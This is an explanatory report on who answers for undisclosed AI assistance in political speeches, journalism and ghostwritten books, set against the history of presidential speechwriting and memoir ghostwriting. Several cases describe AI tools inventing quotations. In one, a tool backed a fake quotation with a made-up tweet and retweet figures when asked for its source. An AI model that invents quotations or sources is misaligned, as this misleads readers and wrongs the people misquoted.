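# Accountability for undisclosed AI assistance in political and journalistic writing

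## Who answers for words that someone else wrote

Politicians, officials and journalists often publish words that someone else wrote. A speechwriter drafts the president's address, a ghostwriter writes the minister's memoirs, and a news agency supplies the report that a local paper prints. Over time, each trade worked out who takes the blame when such a text is wrong. Since ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public in late 2022, the same people have been able to have software write for them, and some do so without telling readers. Accountability for undisclosed AI assistance is the question of who answers for those texts, and whether customs developed for human writers still settle it.

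On 27 June 2025, Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, read out quotations from Swedish feminists in a speech at the Almedalen political festival. She attributed one, about men's power crushing lives, to the journalist Elina Pahnke, who could not remember writing it and could find no trace of it. After Pahnke complained in the newspaper Aftonbladet that August, Busch apologised and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotation, according to The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025). Her team had asked the tool where the line came from, and it cited a deleted tweet, with figures for likes and retweets, and a 2017 article in the magazine Arbetet. Busch concluded that the tool had apparently made up the activity on X as well.

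Busch was the signatory, meaning the person whose name is on a text or who delivers it, and she answered for the mistake. An aide who supplies a bad quotation can usually say where he found it, but in this case the source given was also fabricated.

### Animator, author and principal

In his essay "Footing", published in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman separates several roles that the word "speaker" covers. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and whom they commit. Goffman borrows "principal" from law, where an agent acts on a principal's behalf.

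Often one person fills all three roles, and a case where nobody doubles up makes them easier to see. Suppose a foreign minister reads out a speech at a summit while an interpreter renders it into English. English-speaking delegates hear the interpreter, who is the animator. A speechwriter at the ministry chose the argument and the phrases, so she is the author. The minister is the principal. If the speech promises troops, the promise is his, and nobody will telephone the interpreter to ask when they are coming. Goffman uses simultaneous translation as an example himself, noting that the original speaker often commits himself to words "that someone else wrote for him". (The fit isn't perfect. The interpreter picks the English words, and so does a little of the author's work.)

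Different people can hold these roles in ordinary talk too. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) examines a story in which Ann repeats something her husband, Don, said. Ann speaks the words, but Don composed them and has to answer for them.

Goffman adds that a principal always speaks in some capacity, as a member of a group or the holder of an office, and can switch capacities during a meeting. An op-ed (a signed opinion piece by someone outside the newspaper's staff) may therefore commit a party or a ministry as well as its named author.

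Software generated one line of Busch's speech, a quotation attributed to Pahnke. Quoting someone commits both the speaker and the person quoted to the words, at least in the audience's eyes. At one of the year's main political events, Pahnke was therefore committed to a sentence she had neither written nor approved.

### Attribution, accountability and deception

Disputes about AI writing tend to mix up three questions: who composed the text (attribution), who answers for it (accountability), and what it led its readers to believe (deception). Answering for a text may mean correcting it, apologising, paying damages or losing a job. In a newsroom, accountability takes the form of editorial responsibility, the duty of a named person or publisher to answer for what appears, including errors.

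In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court had to decide who had "made" statements that one company helped write and another issued. Shareholders complained that the prospectuses of the Janus mutual funds gave a false impression that the funds' managers would curb a harmful kind of rapid trading. The management company had helped write the prospectuses, but the fund, a legally separate body, had issued them. The relevant securities rule forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement, including its content and whether to communicate it. Justice Thomas compared this to a speech, which a speechwriter may draft but the person who delivers it controls and takes the credit or blame for. The management company therefore had not made the statements in the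 prospectuses, and the shareholders lost.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought this too narrow. He argued that in ordinary English several people can make one statement together, and that a president makes a statement even when a press officer issues it. He would have looked at control, participation and audience, and on these facts would have let a court find that the managers also made the statements.

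The ruling covers only private lawsuits under one securities rule, so it doesn't decide what a columnist owes her readers, but the same disagreement arises there. Under Thomas's test, the signatory is responsible even if a language model composed the words, because the signatory had the final say. Breyer's test would also allow blame for the aide who typed the prompt or the editor who approved the copy. Neither test offers a way to hold the software accountable, and it has no money or reputation to lose.

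Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction, when a text carries the name of someone who has never seen it. Charlotte Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of failures for the trade title Press Gazette, includes the case of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Cleveland. In September 2026, Cleveland.com put her byline on a story that came out while she was on her honeymoon. Durbin said she had not written or reviewed it. The site called this an error and changed the byline to its "Express Desk", which produces copy with AI tools and staff review. Until then, readers would have blamed Durbin for any mistake they found in the story.

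A byline can deceive readers even when the text under it contains no errors. In 2007 it emerged that a publicist at Jacksonville State University had routinely written the weekly newspaper column of its president, William Meehan. The complaint was that people who saw Meehan's name on the column believed he had written it, not that the column contained errors. First Things' *Ghostwriter Town* compares the case to students buying term papers.

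Steven Rosenbaum had almost the opposite problem. His book *The Future of Truth*, about AI and truth, came out in May 2026 with a note in the acknowledgments that he had used AI. Disclosing that AI or another person helped with a text does not make the text accurate, and 26 of the book's quotations were faulty. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it, so even readers who knew about the AI use could come away with false beliefs about what she thinks. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) wrote that he should have caught the errors and that the responsibility was his.

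Blaming an AI tool is a poor way to answer for what one has published. A Dutch reporter found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts on a journalism blog by Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland. One of the people he misquoted responded in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that blaming a chatbot offers little accountability. Vandermeersch did call his own conduct wrong. He also admitted that he had noticed invented quotations in two articles late in 2025 and corrected neither at the time, which is arguably the worse failure because by then he knew about them.

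### A ladder of AI assistance

"I used AI" can describe a corrected typo or an article that no human has read. The table follows one invented sentence from a city councillor's op-ed through five steps. Her own version reads: "I voted against the 12 per cent cut to the libary budget, because it will probably close two branches in our poorest wards."

| Step | What the software does | What readers see |
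|---|---|---|
| Spell-check | Corrects a misspelling | I voted against the 12 per cent cut to the library budget, because it will probably close two branches in our poorest wards. |
| AI editing | Polishes her wording | I voted against the 12 per cent cut to the library budget, which will close two branches in our poorest wards. |
| AI condensing | Shortens her text | I opposed a library cut that will close two branches. |
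| AI drafting | Composes from the instruction "op-ed against the library cut" | Libraries are a lifeline for working families, and I will fight to keep every branch open. |
| Unattended publication | Composes and posts, with no person reading | Councillor pledges to reverse 15 per cent library cut. |

Editing removes her word "probably", and with it an honest doubt. Condensing replaces a vote, which anyone can look up, with an opinion. Drafting adds a promise she never thought of, although she can still delete it. At the top level, the promise is firmer, the figure is wrong, and nobody was in a position to notice.

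Editors disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable, even when writers ask for roughly the same help. The Australian site Crikey took down four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, after she said she had used ChatGPT on one of them to proofread, check spelling, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasings. Crikey's guidelines ban AI, though its editor conceded that nobody had sent them to Tarnawsky. A few months later, Marie Claire Australia printed a film article with a chatbot's remark about its own rewording in the middle. The magazine's publisher said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which company policy allows.

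The lower steps can look safer than they are. Rosenbaum's book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and he says AI "fixed" some quotations along the way. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, put his draft of a book review through an AI tool, which added material from a Guardian review of the same novel. He didn't notice, and the New York Times, which had published the piece, ended its relationship with him. Polishing software may not distinguish between a writer's prose, which she is free to change, and other people's words, which she isn't.

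Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, used AI to shorten a draft of a column before sending it to the Financial Times, which added a note that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. Cath Ellis, an academic at Western Sydney University, used AI at an earlier stage. She loaded 40,000 words of her own material into Microsoft's Copilot, which produced the basis of her early drafts. She described the result as written "with" AI and not "by" it, but the Sydney Morning Herald removed the article. The Wall Street Journal defended an AI-drafted column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Tobitt lists all three cases, which occurred within about three months of one another in 2026.

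In an extreme case, the website network Brown Brothers Media published large numbers of AI-generated articles under the names of invented people. One began with a chatbot message saying that it now had its sources and would write the article. The company says human editors now review everything, but the magazine Futurism, which exposed the practice, reported that the sites still appeared to be publishing fully AI-generated work.

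A text can also reach the top step through neglect. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, submitted a summary of a defence bill amendment that Anthropic's Claude had drafted, with the chatbot's label still in it. This account comes from *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills* (2026) in Raw Story, a hostile outlet, but anyone who had read the text carefully would probably have removed the label.

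### Four conditions for tolerating a hidden writer

People have long tolerated hidden writers, though not everywhere and not without complaint. Four conditions seem to explain most of that tolerance. They are this report's own working list for comparing practices, and no profession has endorsed them as a set.

1. The signatory adopts the words, taking them on as their own and answering for them.
2. Readers know the convention.
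3. The helper is a person, who can object to the text and answer questions about it.
4. Drafts or other records let outsiders check afterwards.

Speechwriters put most weight on whether the speaker adopts the words as their own. Iwona Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, surveyed twenty speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments. One, who wrote for a Cambridge vice-chancellor, said that nobody should deliver a speech they do not entirely endorse. Another described hours of conversation with the Swedish prime minister before drafting. Respondents saw an ethical problem where speaker and writer barely work together, or where lobbyists supply the text. Świątczak-Wasilewska found the respondents through professional conferences, and they were defending their own trade, so the survey is better evidence of the ideal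 than of how often speakers meet it. Under that ideal, signatories know what a text contains before they put their name to it. A busy minister can neglect this as easily when a person wrote the draft as when a machine did.

It is much more doubtful that readers know the convention. The communication scholar Ernest Bormann argued in 1961 that ghostwriting deceives audiences in a way akin to plagiarism, and the standard reply is that everybody knows about speechwriters. For presidents that is probably true. *Ghostwriter Town* grants this but gives the example of an elderly woman in Des Moines who reads an op-ed by her local congressman and has every reason to think he wrote it. If everyone knew, printing the aide's name next to his would do no harm. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites a similar observation, that most speeches would be spoiled if the speaker closed by thanking the speechwriter. That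 doesn't quite prove deception, since an audience may know about the speechwriter and prefer not to be reminded. With AI there is hardly a convention yet, and a reader would need to learn that the Financial Times forbids what the Wall Street Journal defends.

A human helper can refuse to write something. Under the candour rule in Pro Rhetoric's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics*, speechwriters should confront a client who asks for deceptive, misleading or false material, but in practice they vary in what they will refuse. One of Świątczak-Wasilewska's respondents would quit before writing a speech that aimed to harm people, while another had written against his or her own beliefs "a million times" and regarded it as the job. Language models also decline some requests and flag some doubtful claims. They differ more clearly from speechwriters in how they can answer questions afterwards. A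 speechwriter asked about a quotation can remember finding it or admit to not remembering. A language model without a record of its sources can only compose another plausible answer, and the one Busch's team received included retweet figures.

Records helped expose a false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, which the New York Times printed in April 2026. The quotation was really an AI tool's summary of his views. Michelle Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, describes how a reader named Iris searched his March speeches, could not find the remark, and asked the reporter about it on Bluesky the day after publication. The Times did not correct the article until 1 May. In the correction, the editors wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, an admission that CJR called humiliating.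 The tool had supplied a link to a video of a speech along with its supposed transcript, so the reporter had the means to check the quotation from the start.

But Iris could check only because politicians' speeches are public. The reporter's exchange with the tool was private, and the paper declined to tell Cyca which tool it was. In principle, a chat log is a fuller record than a ghostwriter's notebook, since it can preserve every instruction and draft. Ellis's university could state exactly how many words she had uploaded. However, the log belongs to the person who signed the text or to the company that runs the chatbot, and outsiders see only what either chooses to release.

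## How presidents came to own words written by their speechwriters

Readers of George Washington's Farewell Address could not see its drafts, which were the work of three men. The address was an open letter, published in a Philadelphia newspaper on 19 September 1796, in which the first American president explained why he would not seek a third term. James Madison wrote a version when Washington was thinking of retiring after one term, and sent it with a letter dated 20 June 1792, which the New York Public Library catalogues as *James Madison to George Washington*. Washington wrote his own draft and sent it to Alexander Hamilton, his former Treasury secretary, on 15 May 1796. According to Consider the Source New York's *First draft of farewell address*, it already warned against regional parties and permanent foreign alliances. Hamilton sent back a draft on 10 August. Mount Vernon's *George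 Washington's Farewell Address* recounts that he kept only the first few paragraphs of Madison's version and rewrote the text extensively, and that Washington made the final edits. The main opinions were therefore Washington's, but many of the sentences were Hamilton's.

Hamilton kept quiet about his part in writing Washington's Farewell Address. According to Mount Vernon's *The Farewell Address*, he bought a copy from a street seller on Broadway and joked to his wife that the man didn't know he was selling Hamilton his own work. The secret lasted some years, but by June 1823 Thomas Jefferson wrote of "conflicting claims" to the authorship, in a letter included in the Library of Congress guide *George Washington's Farewell Address*. The dispute was about literary credit, and the advice had been published as Washington's regardless of who wrote the sentences.

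Nineteenth-century presidents gave few speeches and mostly wrote their own, with occasional help. William Seward suggested phrases for Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural address (Phelps and Pace, *Judson Churchill Welliver, Wordsmith*). The first full-time presidential speechwriter was Judson Welliver, a newspaperman whom Warren Harding brought into the White House in March 1921 (Donaldson-Evans, *The President's New Speech Writer*), although his title was "literary clerk". According to Time's *National Affairs*, he could soon imitate Harding's style well enough to bewilder the White House reporters.

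In several accounts, a foreign correspondent asked Harding about Europe and Harding referred the correspondent to Welliver, who "handles these matters for me". Phelps and Pace caution that the story may be uncorroborated. If it is true, Harding was delivering views on Europe that he could not have explained, and he was much less involved in what was written for him than Washington, who corrected Hamilton's punctuation.

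Welliver stayed on under Calvin Coolidge and left in November 1925. How much he wrote for Coolidge is still disputed. When the columnist William Safire credited Welliver with Coolidge's eloquence in 1987, the director of the Coolidge foundation replied that the president's son insisted his father had written his own speeches.

Franklin Roosevelt used writers far more openly. Brookings' *What Now?* (2008), by the former Eisenhower speechwriter Stephen Hess, lists a professor, a judge, a playwright and a poet among them. The professor, Raymond Moley, drafted the first inaugural address, which Roosevelt delivered on 4 March 1933. Five nights earlier, Roosevelt had copied Moley's draft out by hand, making changes as he went. By his own account, Moley threw the original on the fire and told Roosevelt that the speech was now his. Roosevelt's handwritten copy went into the archive with a misleading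 note describing it as the original manuscript.

Theodore Sorensen, who had worked for John F. Kennedy since 1953, drafted much of the inaugural address of 20 January 1961. When people asked whether he had written its most famous line, he liked to answer "Ask not". (His part in Kennedy's book *Profiles in Courage* caused more trouble.)

Demand for speeches kept growing. Herbert Hoover averaged eight public appearances a month, Kennedy nearly nineteen and Bill Clinton more than twenty-eight, according to figures Hess takes from Robert Schlesinger's history of the speechwriters. Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, had a Research and Writing Staff with its own managers. Ken Khachigian joined it soon after law school and later became Ronald Reagan's chief speechwriter, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Writing For 37* (2011). By Gerald Ford's time the editorial office had thirty to forty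 employees, and Ford gave about 1,200 speeches and sets of remarks in two and a half years.

### From assignment sheet to speech card

*Executive Editor (Theis) and, Special Assistant to the President (Orben), Editorial Staff*, the Ford Library's guide to the files of President Ford's two chief speechwriters, describes how his speeches were written. The chief speechwriter sent a writer an assignment sheet with the subject, length, deadline, a researcher's name and a list of people to consult. The writers often met with Ford first to hear what he wanted to say. The chief edited the first draft and returned it, sometimes several times. A research unit then checked the facts, and White House and departmental aides read the text for clearance, their formal agreement that the president could say it.

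Work on a State of the Union address usually starts with a call to every Cabinet agency for a paragraph or so on its achievements and goals, according to UVA Today's *Speechwriters' Burden Is To Make Their President Shine*. Ford's 1975 address took seven drafts, and at least fifteen officials had to clear it.

In most White Houses before Barack Obama's, the staff secretary, who controls the paper going to and from the president, was central to clearing speeches. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) draws on interviews with former staff secretaries. Phil Brady, who held the job under George H. W. Bush, always sent speeches to the White House counsel for legal review and to the chief of staff, and to national security or budget officials when the subject called for it. Comments sometimes came back "180 degrees apart", and his office had to reconcile them. Under George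 W. Bush, fact-checkers footnoted every factual assertion, and the secretaries of state and defense personally cleared important speeches on national security. Raul Yanes, staff secretary in Bush's second term, spent roughly 40 per cent of his time on speeches.

An email from the staff secretary's office under Donald Trump, held among Justice Department records, gives an idea of how quickly drafts were reviewed, though it circulated talking points on car imports rather than a speech. The sender wanted "affirmative clearance" by six that evening from the White House counsel, the Justice Department and two trade and economic offices, and invited comments from everyone else. Any of those four offices could hold up the text by not replying, but a missing reply from anyone else mattered little.

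Brett Kavanaugh, George W. Bush's staff secretary from 2003 to 2006 and now a Supreme Court justice, said that when an adviser objected, the policy staff first tried to settle the matter among themselves. If they couldn't, Kavanaugh or the speechwriter took it to the president, and Kavanaugh thought it essential to present the objection neutrally. These accounts come from former officials describing their own diligence, so the system was probably less orderly than they suggest. Not every president wanted such a system. Under Obama, the speechwriters met the president directly, and the staff secretary's office ran no separate fact-check or clearance.

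Presidents then changed the text themselves. Ford revised the 1975 address almost until he delivered it on 15 January. George W. Bush called the staff secretary with edits in the evenings and at seven on weekend mornings. According to the George W. Bush Library, he underlined almost every sentence on the small printed cards he spoke from and sometimes made last-minute changes to them.

Approving the final text and delivering it is the step that makes the president accountable to the public. The staff who clear a speech are responsible to the president. Rhett Dawson, an aide to Reagan, said that whoever hands the president a speech has to know it is right and vouch for it.

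On 28 January 2003, George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium from Africa. That July, the White House conceded that the claim should not have been in the speech. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said his agency had wrongly cleared it, and Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, admitted that he had forgotten earlier warnings about the intelligence. At a press conference on 30 July, Bush said that he took personal responsibility for everything he said. Records of the clearance process helped to establish who had failed, but Bush remained responsible for the claim. He nevertheless won re-election the following year.

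### Who keeps the drafts

Ford's papers came to his library as a gift, because presidents then owned what they and their staff wrote. The speechwriters' files contain about 82,000 pages, but some speeches are missing. Archivists have found only one draft of a September 1974 talk to the Washington Press Club, and it was in the press secretary's files.

Congress changed the rule after Nixon resigned and made an agreement that would have allowed the eventual destruction of his Oval Office tapes. It first took control of Nixon's records, then passed the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The Act gives the United States ownership of the records that presidents and their staff create in their official work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). A president must document deliberations and decisions and, with narrow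 exceptions, may not destroy the records, which pass to the National Archives when the president leaves office. The public must then wait at least five years for access, and up to twelve for some categories.

The U.S. Code defines documentary material to include recordings "whether in analog, digital, or any other form". By that definition, a White House speechwriter's official exchange with a chatbot would seem to be a presidential record, just as a marked-up draft is, though the public would have to wait years to read it.

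The courts are now deciding whether presidents must obey the Presidential Records Act. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the whole Act is unconstitutional and the president need not follow it. Federal judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the White House must keep preserving its records, Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The administration appealed. Its lawyers argue that record-keeping is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The appeal judges pressed the government hard at the October hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, but the court had not announced a decision by early December. If the government wins, presidents could again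 decide which drafts to keep.

### Kinnock, McIver and Frum

On 23 August 1987, Senator Joe Biden, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, closed a debate at the Iowa State Fair by asking why he was the first in his family to go to university. The question, and much of what followed it, came from a speech by Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party. Biden had credited Kinnock before, but he did not that day. The New York Times and the Des Moines Register reported the similarity on 12 September, and Biden withdrew from the race on 23 September.

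Nobody had objected to Biden's paid speechwriters, who, unlike Kinnock, had agreed to let him use their words. Biden had also borrowed Kinnock's life story. He later acknowledged that relatives on his mother's side had gone to college, so the passage would have been misleading even if his own speechwriter had written it. The convention lets a politician describe his life in someone else's words, but the description has to be true.

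Biden's use of Kinnock's words may not have ended his campaign on its own. Reporters also found unattributed lines from Robert Kennedy, a plagiarised law school paper and exaggerated claims about Biden's academic record. His aides took the blame for the Kennedy lines. If they were right, Biden had used their draft without knowing where part of it came from. Anyone who signs or delivers text written by someone else runs the same risk.

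Melania Trump ran into a similar problem at the Republican convention on 18 July 2016, when parts of her speech closely matched Michelle Obama's address to the Democrats in 2008. She had told NBC beforehand that she wrote the speech with as little help as possible. The campaign denied any copying for a day and a half. On 20 July, Meredith McIver, a writer employed by Donald Trump's company, said in a statement that Melania Trump had read her some passages from Obama's speech over the telephone as examples of what she admired. McIver wrote them down, put some of the phrasing into the draft, and did not check it against the original. She offered to resign, but the Trumps refused.

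By McIver's account, the speaker knew where the passages came from and McIver didn't check them, so both shared responsibility for the mistake. Yet only McIver apologised. Usually the writer stays in the background and the person who delivers the words answers for them, but here McIver answered in the speaker's place. An aide's confession can explain how an error happened, but the person who gave the speech is still responsible for it.

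Credit for a phrase caused trouble for David Frum, a speechwriter for George W. Bush. He proposed "axis of hatred" for the State of the Union address of 29 January 2002, and the chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, changed it to "axis of evil". Bush applied the phrase to Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Frum's wife, Danielle Crittenden, proudly told friends by email that her husband was responsible for it, and the online magazine Slate published the email. When Frum left the White House weeks later, the columnist Robert Novak suggested that he had lost his job because of the email. Frum and the White House denied this, and Frum said he had already given notice.

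Whatever the reason for his departure, people noticed the email because it broke a rule, which Phelps and Pace describe as speechwriters' obligation to preserve "the illusion that the president is the wellspring of his own eloquence". Iran's government had no reason to care whether Frum or Gerson had chosen the noun, because the threat came from Bush. Speechwriters often keep silent only temporarily. Frum told the story in a book the next year, and former presidential speechwriters have their own club, named after Welliver.

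### Whether hidden speechwriting deceives

Ernest Bormann, who compared ghostwriting to plagiarism in 1961, objected to more than the misplaced credit. He argued that voters judge candidates partly by how they talk, so a politician who delivers a witty and learned speech ought to be witty and learned. Skilled speechwriters make this harder to judge. *Speechwriting in the first year*, the Miller Center's summary of a 2016 discussion, reports that Khachigian advised writers to listen until they hear the president's voice in their heads. Clinton's writers studied tapes of his ad-libs and put similar language into later speeches, so even lines that sounded spontaneous might have been scripted.

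Defenders of speechwriting usually reply that everyone knows about it, and they also point out that a president has to deliver the words and then defend them to reporters and opponents without a script. Clinton's ad-libs support their case, because those words were his own. Mary Kate Cary recalls in Peeples's *Presidential Speechwriters Swap Stories at Library of Congress Roundtable* that George H. W. Bush told his writers never to give him a speech so perfect that he had nothing to add.

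The reply works better for policy than for character. Listeners can hold a president to a promised tax cut whether or not he wrote the words himself. But knowing that speechwriters exist doesn't tell them whether his humour is his own, and if they vote for him partly because he seems funny, Bormann has a point. Press conferences and debates give them some chance to find out.

Defenders also say little about texts that the president never delivers. Ford's staff received about two hundred requests a week for presidential messages and wrote about fifty. A separate unit drafted routine letters for his signature. Lisa Brown, a staff secretary under Obama, often authorised the autopen, a machine that reproduces the president's signature. Once she had dealt with a routine matter with Obama, later versions did not need to go to him. He was still answerable for them, but he had adopted a type of letter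 rather than the words of each one. Most people who receive a birthday greeting from the president probably don't mind that he hasn't approved its wording.

### The same speech with an AI draft

A president can adopt an AI draft much as he adopts a speechwriter's. If he reads it, changes it and delivers it, he answers for it just as Bush answered for the uranium claim. If he delivers it without reading it first, he is in Harding's position. The argument from public knowledge applies less well to AI. Americans have had a century to learn that presidents employ writers, but an audience that assumes a person drafted the speech may also assume that a person checked it.

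AI software doesn't provide a colleague with the standing to object to a speech. Jerry Jones, staff secretary to Nixon and Ford, said that his job was to send every clever proposal to its "natural enemy" inside the government and see whether it survived. He was talking about policy papers, but speech clearance works in much the same way. A language model can criticise a draft when asked, and may catch errors that tired officials miss. But it doesn't run a department that will have to carry out the president's promise, and it can't insist that he hear its objection before he speaks, so someone in the office has to decide that the objection matters.

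The office, rather than the speechwriter, runs staff review, so a White House could review an AI draft the same way it reviews a human one. Obama's White House had no separate review, but his speechwriters worked with him in person and could ask what he meant. An office that dropped both the writers and the review would have neither safeguard. The risk is greater for legislators with only a few aides, because they may never have had a formal review.

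The records are also weaker outside the White House. Members of Congress own their office papers and are not covered by the Presidential Records Act, so a senator who drafts a speech with a chatbot can delete the conversation.

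## Ghostwritten memoirs and what the signed name promises

A president who publishes a memoir vouches for facts about his own life, often in sentences a ghostwriter wrote, whereas in a speech he mostly commits himself to policies. Ghostwriters usually sign a contract, while speechwriters follow the customs of an office, so with a memoir it is easier to see who promised what to whom.

### How a ghostwritten book is made

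The ghostwriter interviews the signatory, reads letters and diaries, talks to colleagues or relatives, drafts the chapters and sends them back for correction. Busy signatories tend to miss interviews. *Collaboration and Ghostwriting Agreements* (2022), a chapter in the legal guide of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, recommends preventing this with a contract that states how many hours the signatory must give and by when.

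If the politician and the ghostwriter sign no contract, US copyright law may treat the book as a joint work. Each would then own an equal share, and neither could sell a publisher exclusive rights without the other's consent. Politicians rarely want to give a ghostwriter that veto, so the contract usually gives the signatory the copyright and final approval of the manuscript. It also normally binds the ghostwriter to confidentiality. In return, the ghostwriter gets a fee or a share of the income. In one common arrangement, the ghostwriter takes the larger part of the advance (the money a publisher pays before the book sells). The signatory then collects all the royalties until each has received an agreed sum, after which they share the royalties.

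The person who signs the contract makes separate promises to the publisher. The Authors Guild's *Stop Forcing Authors to Take Unlimited Financial Risks* explains that a warranty is a promise that something is true. An indemnity obliges the author to cover the publisher's losses if it isn't. In the Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract*, the author warrants that the book is original and defames nobody, and that its factual statements are "true or are based upon reasonable research for accuracy". Many publishers ask for more, and the Authors Guild complains that their standard contracts make authors pay to defend the book even against claims that fail. Publishers reply that only the author can know whether the promises are true, an argument made in *Author Warranties*, a guide from IBPA, an American publishers' association.

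If a former mayor's memoir accuses a builder of bribery, and the builder sues the publisher and wins, the publisher can recover its losses from the mayor. Whether the mayor can recover them from his ghostwriter depends on their agreement. The Alliance of Independent Authors' *Sample Ghostwriter Agreement 1* (2019), which covers commissioned stories rather than memoirs, has the writer promise that the text contains nothing libellous and indemnify the client. The Authors Guild advises ghostwriters to exclude from such promises anything the other party supplied or approved. With that exclusion, the mayor would pay, because he told the ghostwriter about the bribe.

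Readers are not parties to any of these contracts. Someone who buys the mayor's book gets no warranty from him, and usually learns about the ghostwriter only if the book credits one.

### What a credit line tells readers

US copyright law has no rule for how a joint work must credit its writers, so the collaborators negotiate the wording, the order of the names and their size on the cover. Readers can learn much more from some of the usual forms of credit than from others.

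| Credit | What a reader can reasonably conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both names on the cover | Two people made the book, and a reporter could question either | *The Art of the Deal* |
| "By A with B", or "by A, as told to B" | The story is A's, and B probably wrote many of the sentences | *I Am Malala*, by Malala Yousafzai with Christina Lamb |
| Acknowledgements only | Someone helped, perhaps with research and perhaps with whole chapters | *Profiles in Courage* |
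| None | Nothing, so many readers will assume that A wrote it | *It Takes a Village* |

None of these forms shows whether the named author read the manuscript closely. A vague acknowledgement can also mislead readers more than no acknowledgement, because it seems to settle the matter.

### Kennedy's Pulitzer Prize

John F. Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage*, a set of short biographies of eight senators who risked their careers on principle, came out in January 1956 and won the 1957 Pulitzer Prize for biography. On 7 December 1957 the columnist Drew Pearson said on Mike Wallace's ABC interview programme that Kennedy had used a ghostwriter. Kennedy's father wanted to sue for fifty million dollars. Kennedy's lawyer, Clark Clifford, and Robert Kennedy met the network's executives, and ABC backed down, although Pearson and Wallace stood by the story.

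A week after the broadcast, ABC vice-president Oliver Treyz told viewers that the company had looked into the charge and that the book "was written by Sen. Kennedy". Broadcasting's *Treyz Apologizes on ABC-TV For Remark on 'Wallace' Show* adds that the network asked stations that would show the programme later to cut Pearson's remarks.

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, helped end the dispute by swearing in an affidavit that he had only assisted with research and other materials. The Washington Examiner's *Ghost's Story* calls the affidavit false. The preface did thank Sorensen for "his invaluable assistance", but Kennedy added that line only after Sorensen asked to be mentioned.

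In 1980 the historian Herbert Parmet concluded that Kennedy had acted mainly as an overseer, or at most "a sponsor and editor", and that the literary craftsmanship was Sorensen's (McLellan, 2010, *Theodore Sorensen and 'Profiles in Courage'*). Sorensen finally described his part in his 2008 memoir, *Counselor*. He wrote that he "did a first draft of most chapters" and had accepted a sum of money from Kennedy in 1957, according to a newspaper review quoted in History News Network's *Sorensen Finally Admits Collaborating on JFK's 'Profiles in Courage'*. He had normally received half the income from articles he ghosted for Kennedy. For the book he got a large flat fee, and BookPage's *Longtime JFK aide Sorensen recalls his life in the West Wing* (2008) notes that he wouldn't disclose the amount.

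Even then Sorensen denied that he was the real author, and credited Kennedy with the idea and much of the writing. Historians still disagree. Craig Fehrman attributes the structure, the first draft and even the idea of making it a book to Sorensen, while Fredrik Logevall argues that Kennedy chose the senators and shaped the arguments. Kennedy's surviving notes, some of which he showed to reporters as proof of his authorship, contain no draft of any substantial part of the book.

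If Logevall is right, Kennedy had a fair claim to the book's opinions, and he certainly took responsibility for them. But he may still not have deserved the Pulitzer, which rewards research and writing, because adopting another person's words doesn't make someone a good writer. Sorensen was also a compromised witness, because Kennedy had agreed in May 1957, about seven months before the affidavit, to pay him.

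### Clinton's collaborator and Trump's

When First Lady Hillary Clinton published *It Takes a Village* in January 1996, people in Washington had already heard that somebody else wrote it. The White House invited several journalists to her study to inspect the manuscript, including legal pads in her handwriting. One of them, Time's James Carney, had no doubt that she had written "great parts" of the book. But the White House also admitted that Barbara Feinman, an experienced ghostwriter hired by the publisher, had collaborated on about eight chapters, which it said Clinton had reworked.

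The details come from Lacayo's *The Ghost and Mrs. Clinton*, published in Time that month. Feinman's fee was $120,000, and industry sources said that Clinton's aides had suggested withholding a quarter of it, which the White House denied. A confidentiality agreement barred Feinman from commenting publicly. Clinton was free to name her, but the acknowledgements named nobody.

The quarrel has several explanations. Lacayo's sources said that Feinman had turned down an offer to ghostwrite Clinton's newspaper column, and that Clinton might have become unhappy with her work during revisions. Feinman, by then Barbara Feinman Todd, gave another explanation in her 2017 memoir *Pretend I'm Not Here*, her first public comment on the dispute in years. She had told the reporter Bob Woodward, off the record, about Clinton's meeting with a "new age healer". He used the story in a book, and she believed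 that Clinton's team had identified her as the source, according to Georgetown College's *The Ghost Professor* (2017). Clinton's handwriting is good evidence that she worked on the text, but the White House chose which pages reporters saw, and only Feinman Todd could give the other side.

Tony Schwartz got much better terms for *The Art of the Deal*, Donald Trump's 1987 memoir. His name is on the cover, and he received half of the $500,000 advance and half the royalties, according to *Donald Trump's Ghostwriter Tells All* (Mayer, 2016). He spent eighteen months on the book. Trump usually lost patience with questions after ten or fifteen minutes, so for eight or nine of those months Schwartz sat in Trump's office almost every morning to gather material.

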